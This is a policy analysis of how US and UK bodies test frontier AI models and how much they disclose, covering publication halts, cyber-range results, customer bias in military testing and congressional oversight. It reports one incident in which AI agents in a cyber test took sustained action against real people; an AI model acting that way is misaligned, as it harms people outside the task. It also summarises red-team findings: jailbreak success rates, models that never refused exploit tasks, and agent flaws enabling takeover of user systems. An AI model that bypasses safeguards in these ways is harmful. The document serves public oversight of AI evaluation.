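The Kimi result also shows why a single percentage can mislead. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the marks but never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code. The strongest comparison models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause publication of reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models. The pause came amid worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed these details from the Journal.

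The Journal's sources were unnamed, and the instruction has never become public. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, responded only with a general statement that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Still, the report seems to be right, because Transformer later described the halt as fact, and three weeks after the Journal's story Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, publicly asked for the halt to end (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

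CAISI then published more often. It released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, nine days after finishing the assessment (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July and a report on GLM-5.3 on 17 September. These three sets of results, all on Chinese models, came out in about three months, compared with three sets in the year before the halt.

The halt may still apply, since nobody has announced an end to it. If it was only meant to last until the agencies had written the framework for Trump's order, it should have ended at the start of August. But in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Most likely, the halt covers American models, and officials either exempted the Chinese ones or soon changed their minds about them.

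It is hard to know what the public lost, because CAISI had not published a separate report on an American model in the year before the halt either. It may have been about to start publishing them, since it seems to have tested a new Mythos model that same month. A report on that model would have been the obvious one to stop.

The centre also kept publishing work that wasn't about a particular company's model. In July NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). By December the centre had published a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

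### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October, came out of a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. The government chose the subject. The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Most of the questions concern ordinary chemistry that could be used for good or harm, because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on obviously harmful requests.

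Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that models weren't more likely to answer questions with a high benefit and a low risk. Models usually still answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

That finding is worrying for safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about uplift, which was one of the things Sehwag wanted to study. The 67% score measures how often a model is right, and Scale had no comparison group of beginners working without a model.

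Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its business is building tests for government and industry, and its policy head told FedScoop it could "easily" build more in other fields. Scale therefore has a commercial reason to make the project look successful. Even so, the public knows more about how models handle dangerous chemistry than it would if Scale had given the results only to the government.

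### What UK AISI publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names American models when it publishes their cyber test results. In May 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks.

The institute runs these simulations on cyber ranges, which are practice networks. The range that Kimi K3 completed in July had no defenders and included a route that the designers had deliberately left open. The model lost no marks for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

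The institute's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. Its designers built a company network that had been through a security review and had no planted way in, so any route a model found would be one they had missed. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

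Defenders can learn a good deal from the sequence of results. In May, a model was reported to be able to follow a long series of steps that someone had planned for it, and by December two models could plan their own.

In a 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish a selection of its results and withhold anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. This is a reasonable rule, but "sensitive" is a broad word and the institute decides what it covers. An outsider who finds no report on a model can't tell whether the institute never tested it or withheld the results.

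Some results come out late. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute mentioned there that it had earlier measured, in internal work, a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. People defending networks could have used that estimate in 2025.

The institute has also published bad news about itself. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is some evidence of candour, though the people affected might have made the incident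 public anyway.

Government bodies need access to models to test them and report the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute might not get to test the two companies' new models, so its reports on American models were also at risk. CAISI has not published anything that could replace those reports.

### What developers print

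System cards are the other source of government findings. Developers write these cards and decide which findings to include and how to word them, but they can publish only what the testers share with them. The NNSA gave Anthropic a summary, so Anthropic could not have published Claude's scores.

In the summer of 2026, Transformer compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This could mean that CAISI found nothing, that it asked the companies not to mention its findings, or that the companies left them out. Transformer suspected that UK AISI was better at finding vulnerabilities, but readers can't confirm that from the cards.

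CAISI does find serious flaws. OpenAI described two that came out of its work with NIST on one of its AI agents. Combined with a known hijacking technique, they could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. OpenAI may have disclosed them because the story reflects well on both the company and CAISI. Companies have much less reason to describe flaws they can't fix.

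The published terms of CAISI's agreements don't make clear whether CAISI can require a company to include a finding in its report, or whether the company needs CAISI's permission to include one. Until that is clear, the lack of a CAISI section in a company's report is very weak evidence about either the model or the tests. UK AISI's separate reports are valuable partly because readers can compare them with what the developer wrote.

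### Nothing on conventional weapons

The US government said in 2024 that its testing taskforce, TRAINS, would cover "conventional military capabilities". Two years later, no results appear to have been published. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's releases has no entry on the subject. The British institute's publications up to May 2026 don't appear to include one either, and its major cyber reports since then don't cover the subject. Defence ministries may well have run such tests for themselves, and the civilian testers wouldn't necessarily list them.

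Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the Pentagon found that a model was good at planning air strikes, a rival army would want to know which model it was and where it still made mistakes. The public would have little direct use for that information.

But the public doesn't know whether the taskforce has done any such tests. That matters because the taskforce's military members would be judging abilities that their colleagues might want to buy. Outsiders can compare government results on cyber and chemistry with tests by universities and companies, but neither civilian institute seems to have published a benchmark that would allow the same for conventional warfare.

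### When secrecy helps

The usual arguments for keeping test results secret are that publishing them can guide attackers, help developers train for the test, or reveal what the government knows. These arguments are much stronger for some kinds of results than for others.

The reasons for keeping test results secret are strongest for nuclear questions and unfixed software flaws, and much weaker for the overall ranking of models already on sale. A criminal who wants a model that is good at hacking can guess that the newest and most expensive ones are better, or run a public benchmark. Criminals probably learned little from the British institute's report on GPT-6.2 Astra that they could not have guessed, but a bank could learn from it that a network with no known way in might no longer be safe.

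Fear of misuse also does not explain well which test results the American government publishes. CAISI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that involved building working exploits, and that anyone who runs the model themselves can get around its safeguards. These findings are more useful to an attacker than a score for a closed American model, whose developer can still add safeguards. If fear of misuse were the main reason for secrecy, CAISI would have more reason to hold back its reports on Chinese models than those on American ones.

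The pattern has innocent explanations. Attackers would soon find out about GLM-5.2's safeguards anyway, and American companies considering the model needed the warning. The confidentiality agreements also cover only American developers. But the pattern also suits a centre whose mandate includes promoting American AI, and Senator Budd's office praised the reports for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

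Another argument for secrecy is that developers cooperate voluntarily and might stop if testers embarrassed them. OpenAI's decision to let UK AISI test its models with the safeguards off and publish the results weakens this argument. But a report that a model is very good at hacking is partly good publicity for its developer, and companies might object more to a report that a model's safeguards were poor.

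Government secrecy also makes the public rely more on companies' tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, a competitor's model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. Readers could check its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability against CAISI's, published 12 days earlier. They have no such check when a company describes the safety of its own unreleased model.

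### Publishing part of a result

Governments already publish partial results in several ways. CAISI releases scores on some private tests without releasing the questions. Its draft guide on uplift describes how to run a test but gives no results, so researchers can criticise the method but learn nothing about any particular model. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. People can learn from a report on trends that models in general are getting more dangerous, but they learn little about which one to avoid.

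Both institutes also express results as a delay, such as "four to seven months behind". This is easy to understand and reveals almost nothing about the tests. It is less helpful for the leading model, because there is no model ahead of it to compare it with.

For the most sensitive subjects, a tester could publish only whether a model passed, or a broad range for its score. Suppose a government restricts any model that scores over 70 on a secret test of dangerous knowledge, and a company's next three models score 20, 68 and 71.

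| Model | True score | Pass or fail | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | Pass | 0–40 |
| Second | 68 | Pass | 61–80 |
| Third | 71 | Fail | 61–80 |

A pass or fail alone would show the public no difference between the first two models and give no warning that the third was likely to fail. People would notice the jump from the first to the second if they saw ranges instead, but they could not tell that the third had crossed the threshold. Publishing both would solve most of these problems, but it would also reveal that the threshold lies somewhere between 61 and 80.

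Weak elicitation could make the results misleading under either system. A tester who spent only an afternoon on the second model might have recorded 40 and put it in the lowest range, so testers would also need to publish how many hours they spent and whether the safeguards were off.

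## Does being a customer distort the tests?

No public evidence shows that a military customer has altered the result of an AI test. But customers can influence a test without falsifying anything, as the US Army once did while testing its own equipment. Customers can also be unusually careful testers, since their own people suffer when a product fails. Whether testers are biased toward leniency or strictness depends largely on how much each kind of mistake would harm them.

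### When to flag a model

Testers are rarely certain whether a model is dangerous, so they have to act on a probability. If they flag a harmless model as dangerous, they raise a false alarm. If they pass a dangerous one, they give it a false clearance. Suppose a tester puts the probability of danger at p, and that a false alarm would cost c_FA and a false clearance c_FC. On average, flagging the model costs (1 − p) × c_FA and clearing it costs p × c_FC. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

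p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FC)

This table applies the rule to four testers with invented costs.

| Tester | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a false clearance | Flags the model when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no use for the model | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Wants to use the model | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Wants to use it and suffers more if it fails | 3 | 27 | 0.10 |
| Gets early access by flagging it | 0.5 | 9 | about 0.05 |

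If all four testers think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the one who only wants to use it will clear it and the other three will flag it. Their decisions differ only because they have different things to lose.

In the third row, the two effects of being a customer cancel out because both losses have tripled. If the loss from a false clearance had only doubled, to 18, the threshold would be 0.14, and some bias towards clearing the model would remain. If it had risen sixfold, to 54, the customer would be more cautious than the tester with no use for the model. Nobody has published such losses for the NSA or the NNSA, so the direction of their bias remains an empirical question.

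Any distortion may also vary with the danger being tested. The armed forces suffer directly if a model that leaks secrets or misreads orders is wrongly cleared. If a cleared model helps an amateur make a poison, the victims will mostly be civilians, and the armed forces will lose little more than anyone else. The same agency could therefore be strict about reliability but lax about misuse by the public.

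The fourth row resembles the NSA's position under Executive Order 14409, because flagging a model gives the government early access to it. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials should also help other agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to flagged models where appropriate. Flagging a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean the NSA loses access to it.

### Five points where a customer's interest can enter

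The formula takes p as given, but a customer can also influence the evidence p is based on. This can happen when people choose what to test, set the danger threshold, decide how hard to try, write up the result and act on it.

Testers who are also customers could bias their choice of subjects by leaving out those where a bad result might interrupt a purchase. To detect this, outsiders would need a dated list of the subjects the testers considered and rejected, to compare with what other governments test. For example, President Trump's order covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. That choice suits the NSA, which works on computer networks, but the order also followed public alarm about Mythos's hacking skills, which explains the choice equally well.

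Biased testers would tend to move a threshold after learning how a model they wanted had scored. If the model scores 72 and they then raise the threshold from 70 to 75, the timing is more suspicious than the number. A dated record of each threshold, with the reasons for it, would show such changes. The public has no such record for hacking, because the benchmark is classified, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* pointed out.

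Testers who hoped for a reassuring result could, perhaps without noticing, give a model fewer attempts at each task or leave its safeguards on. Logs of hours, attempts and tools would show whether they worked as hard on a favoured supplier's model as on a rival's. A second team could also repeat part of the test. Short deadlines also limit effort, and the pressure for them needn't come from the military. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that an earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. Trump rejected that draft after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation.

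A biased write-up would mostly leave things out. Its summary might give a model's average score but omit its worst answers, or describe a serious failure as an area for improvement. Comparing the summary with the raw records would reveal this, as would asking the testers whether they agreed with the conclusions.

Officials can also ignore a bad result. Bias would show up as unequal treatment, such as restricting one model but not another that scored the same and was already in military use. An outsider would need both the scores and the decisions to see this. A count of restrictions wouldn't be enough, because governments can act on very little testing. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models came before the order's classified testing could have begun. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently reported a loophole in the models' restrictions.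 Commerce restricted the models even though other parts of the government wanted to use them.

### How the US Army tested the Bradley

The best-documented example of a biased customer comes from conventional weapons. In the 1980s the US Army fired weapons at its own Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries soldiers, to test how well it protected them. Congress's auditors reviewed the first phase in GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) and concluded that the results did not show the dangers realistically. The Army had set test conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable, and it reported nothing about the casualties to expect from a missile or shell hit.

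An official who monitored the tests reported that the Army avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. The official also used casualties per shot as the main measure, instead of damage to the vehicle, and warned that the ammunition stored on board would be a major hazard to the crew. The auditors compared this account with what the Pentagon had told Congress and found that the two differed.

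The Army could get favorable results without falsifying any measurements, by using shots that missed the ammunition. Similarly, an AI tester could ask a model only for kinds of help that its safeguards usually block, then accurately report a high refusal rate.

The case also shows a weakness in the idea that users test carefully because they suffer from failures. The soldiers inside the Bradley would suffer if its armour failed, but they didn't design the tests. For the officers running a programme, a bad test result may be a more immediate problem than a battle that might never happen. The costs in the formula are those of the person who decides, which can be quite different from the institution's.

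Tougher tests eventually helped the Bradley's crews. In *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), the advocacy group POGO credited Colonel Jim Burton, an Air Force officer, with insisting on them. The results forced the Army to improve the vehicle's armour and fire protection. POGO campaigns for stricter weapons testing, so it had a reason to emphasise the benefits. The Bradley is famous because its tests went wrong, so this case can't show how often customers bias their tests.

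### The warnings about Grok

In a more recent case, this one involving AI, the problem seems to have come after the tests. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with xAI's Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. The sources said the review had deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

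The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok under President Biden. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little effort by xAI to find flaws by attacking its own model. In July 2025 the same office gave xAI one of its four frontier AI awards. In February 2026 a defence official confirmed an agreement to use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

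Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that Johnson left partly because safety had become an afterthought, and that the responsible AI team had sent memos about Grok's problems up the chain of command. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent tests showed it was unusually easy to corrupt by tampering with its data.

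The NSA's review is evidence that military testers don't always go easy on products their department might use. The agency reported a problem, and some colleagues acted on it. If the Pentagon's interest in buying Grok distorted anything, it distorted the response to the findings.

Even that isn't certain, because xAI could have fixed some of the problems in the fifteen months between the review and the agreement. The Pentagon was also about to lose Claude, then the only model on its most sensitive systems, and a buyer may reasonably accept a known risk if it would otherwise have no model. It would help to know what the department tested before it signed. In a March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether it had put Grok through any test and evaluation, as it normally would with a new purchase.

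Civilian buyers faced a similar conflict. A team at the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, found that xAI's Grok tended towards "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Officials there were still told to put xAI's logo on a website where federal staff can try out models. Grok was not available on the site, largely because of safety concerns. An agency official said the GSA had followed its established procedures.

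### Does an arms race lower the bar?

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the British institute's work with defence scientists, also makes a broader argument about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The paper starts from the principle that engineers need an agreed level of acceptable risk before they can judge a dangerous machine. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Societies settled such limits through public debate, even during the Cold War.

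Nobody has agreed on a limit like this for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, and that they use the fear of losing a race with China to justify faster adoption. Their general tests of what a model can do are replacing the military's tests of whether a particular system is fit for a particular job. As a result, armed forces accept higher failure rates in AI systems than they would tolerate in other equipment. These lower standards may then spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy.

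The standards they have in mind are demanding. The strictest of four common safety levels allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows at most one failure in ten. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, a model that scored 90% on a benchmark would only just reach the loosest level.

Hegseth's January strategy for the Department of War (2026) is strong evidence that the race has made American officials more willing to accept risk. Nine months after Khlaaf and Myers West published their argument, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board would meet monthly to waive any requirements not set by law.

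In the formula, this increases the loss from a false alarm, because every delay now counts as a loss. If a false alarm counted as worse than a false clearance, the threshold would rise above 0.5, and a tester would clear a model that was more likely than not to be dangerous. Hegseth probably didn't mean anything so precise, and he was writing about military use, not danger to the public. But his AI office had a seat on the taskforce that tests models for danger, and the office now had to report on its speed every month.

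His position on testing is less clear. He wanted to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that included test and evaluation, which could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating tests as the obstacle. A speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* has the same ambiguity, but the page presents it as part of an effort to get rid of "naysayers", which makes the second meaning more likely.

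Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is less convincing about who lowered the standards. They mainly blame people in the AI industry, but the clearest statement came from a cabinet secretary. Anthropic, one of the companies they criticise, lost its military business partly because it thought AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence that general tests are replacing military ones is mixed. They point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which gave few details of its testing methods. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute mostly tests whether people could misuse a model, and there is no public sign that the Ministry of Defence has treated its results as approval for military use. In the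 White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification, which Khlaaf and Myers West want to protect. Agencies may still find it hard to do this well within Hegseth's 30 days.

It is also unclear whether military AI now fails more often than older equipment. The examples of undertested systems used in battle come from Israel's war in Gaza, and the Pentagon hasn't published failure rates for the frontier models it uses.

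Khlaaf and Myers West treated claims about dangerous capabilities as largely speculative. That part of their argument is weaker now, because by December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into a practice network that had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Tests of general capability clearly measure something real, even if they don't measure reliability in military use.

### Why a customer might test well

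The opposite view is that a serious customer has to know what a product can do. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the June memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the government depends on technology it didn't design and can't replace, so it needs ways to verify that the technology works. On this view, safeguards help make fast adoption possible, because a commander who expects a model to fail won't rely on it, however quickly the department installs it.

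Compared with an army that uses a model, developers and civilian testers have weaker incentives to test it accurately. A developer wants to sell the model, and a civilian tester may never see it again after release. An army that uses a model every day will notice faults that appear only after months of work. Its specialists can also recognize failures in their own fields. An intelligence analyst, for example, can spot a fluent translation that reverses the meaning of an intercepted message.

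Being a customer also gives the government leverage over developers. CAISI cannot make a developer act on its findings, but a large buyer can refuse to pay, choose a competitor or write its requirements into the contract. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, their testers will know when a model has changed and needs testing again.

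These are good reasons to expect careful tests of whether a model suits the customer, but much weaker reasons to expect careful tests of whether it endangers anyone else. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model could have all four qualities when a soldier uses it and still give a stranger useful advice on making a nerve agent. As a customer, the government has no particular reason to test for that.

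Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agreed with much of the memorandum, including its emphasis on making commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he thought such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questioned whether anyone would trust the Trump administration to do so.

### When a danger is also a selling point

A high score on a test of military uplift can alarm a safety tester and please a buyer, whereas in most product tests the tester and the customer agree on what a good result looks like. The officials who worried about Grok's weak safeguards had colleagues who found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Both groups may well have been describing the same behaviour, since a model that readily plays an enemy probably refuses less.

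The overlap between what safety tests measure and what the military wants from AI is likely to grow. One project in Hegseth's strategy aims to use AI agents in everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A safety test of conventional military capabilities would measure many of the same skills.

A buyer and a safety tester would also want to test different people. Suppose 100 trained officers and 100 untrained volunteers each try to plan supplies for a convoy without a model, then try a similar task with one.

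| Group | Workable plans without the model | Workable plans with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained officers | 80 | 85 | 5 points |
| Untrained volunteers | 10 | 50 | 40 points |

An army deciding whether to buy the model would naturally test it on its own officers and find that it helps them only a little. A safety tester who wants to know what the model could do for a militia needs to test it on people like the militia's members. If officials had only the army's result, they might conclude that the model posed little danger, even though nobody had been dishonest. A published description of the participants would be enough to reveal the problem.

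A customer that wants a dangerous ability doesn't always understate it. A buyer who hopes that a model is good at planning attacks will try hard to bring that ability out, so its testers may find dangers that less interested testers would miss. The buyer may then want to keep the model away from rivals. A military customer could therefore support strict limits on everyone else's use of a model and loose ones on its own. This would look like caution to outsiders, and it might have some of the same benefits for the public.

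### What is known about bias in AI testing

Researchers who study the independence of AI testers have mostly looked at ties to developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one free from undue influence by the developer or by whoever provides the infrastructure for the test. An army that tested a model on its own computers before buying it could meet this definition. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned against letting an organisation provide services to developers and later audit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes government bodies among the possible auditors but is mainly concerned with auditors' ties to the companies they audit.

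Adan and colleagues discuss earlier work on researchers who depend on technology companies for computing power or access, and who feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead companies to withdraw that access. An agency that wants early access to every new model could feel the same pressure, even though it is the paying customer.

Testers can be biased even when they mean well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) draws on forensic science, where experts' expectations can unintentionally influence what they notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. Forensic laboratories had to develop safeguards because expertise alone didn't prevent this bias. A weapons specialist who has spent years hoping for better planning software could be biased in the same way when grading a chatbot's answers.

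None of this is direct evidence that an AI test result was altered. In the ABC News story about CAISSI, critics were worried about what might happen to its findings, not about a known case. The halt to CAISI's publications limited what the public could read, but nobody has shown that it affected the results.

The lack of known cases of altered results is only mildly reassuring, because most of the relevant results are secret. If each altered result had a one in ten chance of becoming known to outsiders, and officials had altered five, there would be a 59% chance that outsiders had heard of none (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The problems with the Bradley tests came to light because an official who had watched them wrote a separate account, which Congress's auditors could compare with the Pentagon's.

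## Who outside the executive can check a classified evaluation?

In Britain and the United States, some legislators, auditors and judges are allowed to read secret documents, so they might be able to see a classified test result. But most of them can't tell the public what they read, and none is known to have reviewed a classified test of a frontier model.

### How a legislature oversees secret work

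Legislatures usually give secret matters to small committees that meet in private. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without a security clearance, though their staff need one. But the agencies have a lot of control over who sees what. They often share secrets in closed briefings, where members can ask questions but may not be able to keep copies or discuss the material with colleagues afterwards.

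Congress can also require an agency by law to report by a fixed date. Such a report often has an unclassified main part and a classified annex for cleared readers. The agency then has to put information in writing even if nobody thinks to ask for it, and a later committee can compare one year's report with the next.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party usually controls this power, and enforcing a subpoena against the executive can take years. Publishing classified information is harder. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to disclose it, but if the president objects within five days, the full Senate has to decide. The House committee has a similar rule, which it first used in 2018 for a memo about FBI surveillance that President Trump was willing to release. Neither chamber has used its rule to overrule a president.

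| Overseer | What it can compel | What it may tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional committee | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena | Unclassified findings; secrets only after a vote |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with exceptions for intelligence | Unclassified versions of its reports |
| US inspector general | Its own agency's records; documents from companies | Unclassified reports and summaries |
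| UK Commons select committee | Papers and witnesses in theory, though ministers can resist | Nearly everything it receives |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Information from the intelligence agencies, unless a minister vetoes it | Reports, minus passages the prime minister removes |
| UK National Audit Office | Documents it reasonably needs for an audit | Reports on whether money was well spent |
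| Judge or tribunal in an information case | The withheld documents, to read in private | A ruling, and any documents it orders released |

### Three American testers, many committees

Congress divides its work by department, so no policy committee is mainly responsible for all three of the American testers.

| Tester | Main policy committees | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | House Science; Senate Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
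| NNSA | House and Senate Armed Services; the two energy committees for the rest of its department | Energy and Water |
| NSA | House and Senate Intelligence; House and Senate Armed Services | Defense |

The intelligence committees have the strongest right to information. By law, agencies such as the NSA must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but it isn't obvious that testing a company's product counts as an intelligence activity. The House Science Committee knows CAISI well, but a January hearing paper from the committee (2026) described the centre's evaluations as unclassified, so its members have little routine reason to receive secret results.

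Suppose the NNSA finds that a model gives slight help with nuclear questions, the NSA scores it just below the threshold for hacking, and CAISI finds it fairly good at dangerous chemistry. The congressional committees overseeing each agency might hear about one mildly worrying result, but no committee would automatically see all three, even though an attacker could use all three abilities. Biden's rule that agencies send their safety results to the AI Safety Institute gave Congress one place to ask for them, but the public text of Trump's replacement memorandum doesn't include that rule.

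Some members could still bring the separate information together if they knew there was something to ask about. The House Oversight Committee can investigate any department, the full appropriations committees fund all of them, and some senators sit on several of the committees in the table.

### Senator Budd's letter and the August questions

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, joined the Intelligence Committee in 2025 and also sat on Armed Services and Commerce, so his committees covered all three testers. On 26 June 2026, after press reports that officials had halted CAISI's publications, Budd (2026) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He copied in the NSA's director and the Commerce Secretary,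 among others.

In a friendly letter, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. He argued mainly that published findings help American companies and researchers, not that they let outsiders check the government. The words "to the extent possible" also left officials free to withhold almost anything. Three weeks later, CAISI released a report on a Chinese model, but it is unclear whether the report was related to the letter.

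Four House members, two from each party, wanted to see the evaluations behind the export controls on Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 18 June they asked for an explanation of the "technical evaluations and red team reports" and the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who had helped prepare them. They offered to meet in a classified setting, which would have dealt with the usual reason for refusing.

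More questions followed in August:

- On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials, in a letter released by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026). They asked who judges whether a model is dangerous, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how officials record any changes they ask a developer to make. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.
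- On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Commerce to justify blocking CAISI's reports and removing its directors. Khanna also asked about Chinese propaganda. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on this in its latest evaluations, although Trump's AI Action Plan told it to study the subject.

Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. No agency's reply to any of these letters appears to be public, though officials may have answered privately or in a classified briefing. In November the White House did not respond to specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre, according to ABC News.

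Members got slightly more information from the companies. Dozens of them wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about recent security failures, and both companies sent some information. It fell short of what the members had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

Departments are not legally required to answer a letter, and they have ignored other letters. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letters* includes demands from 16 October that the Commerce and Energy departments reply to "outstanding oversight requests". None of the letters' titles mentions AI testing.

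### What the defence acts require

Congress usually orders the Pentagon to report on something through the defence authorisation act, which it passes almost every year. The act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025, contains one provision that comes close to a duty to report AI test results. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the provision sets up a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to assess AI models. The team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, and it will close by 2030.

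This should tell the defence committees more about whether the Pentagon's AI works. It is less useful as a check on the military as a customer, because the officer in charge of the assessments also runs the office that awarded contracts to four frontier developers. A briefing doesn't have to be followed by a public report, and a model could change greatly by 2028.

The act also requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the "efficacy, safety, fairness" of AI, and lets Congress look more closely at autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal reasoning, according to Lawfare. Before the act passed, DefenseScoop reported that a steering committee on advanced AI would have to report to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* confirms that the steering committee is in the final text. The committee will study military uses of AI and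 what rivals are doing.

As far as these summaries show, the act does not require CAISI, the NNSA or the NSA to tell Congress what they find when they test a model for danger to the public.

The 2027 defense authorization act may not fill the gap. By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee had a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", which suggests that the subcommittee was more concerned with speed.

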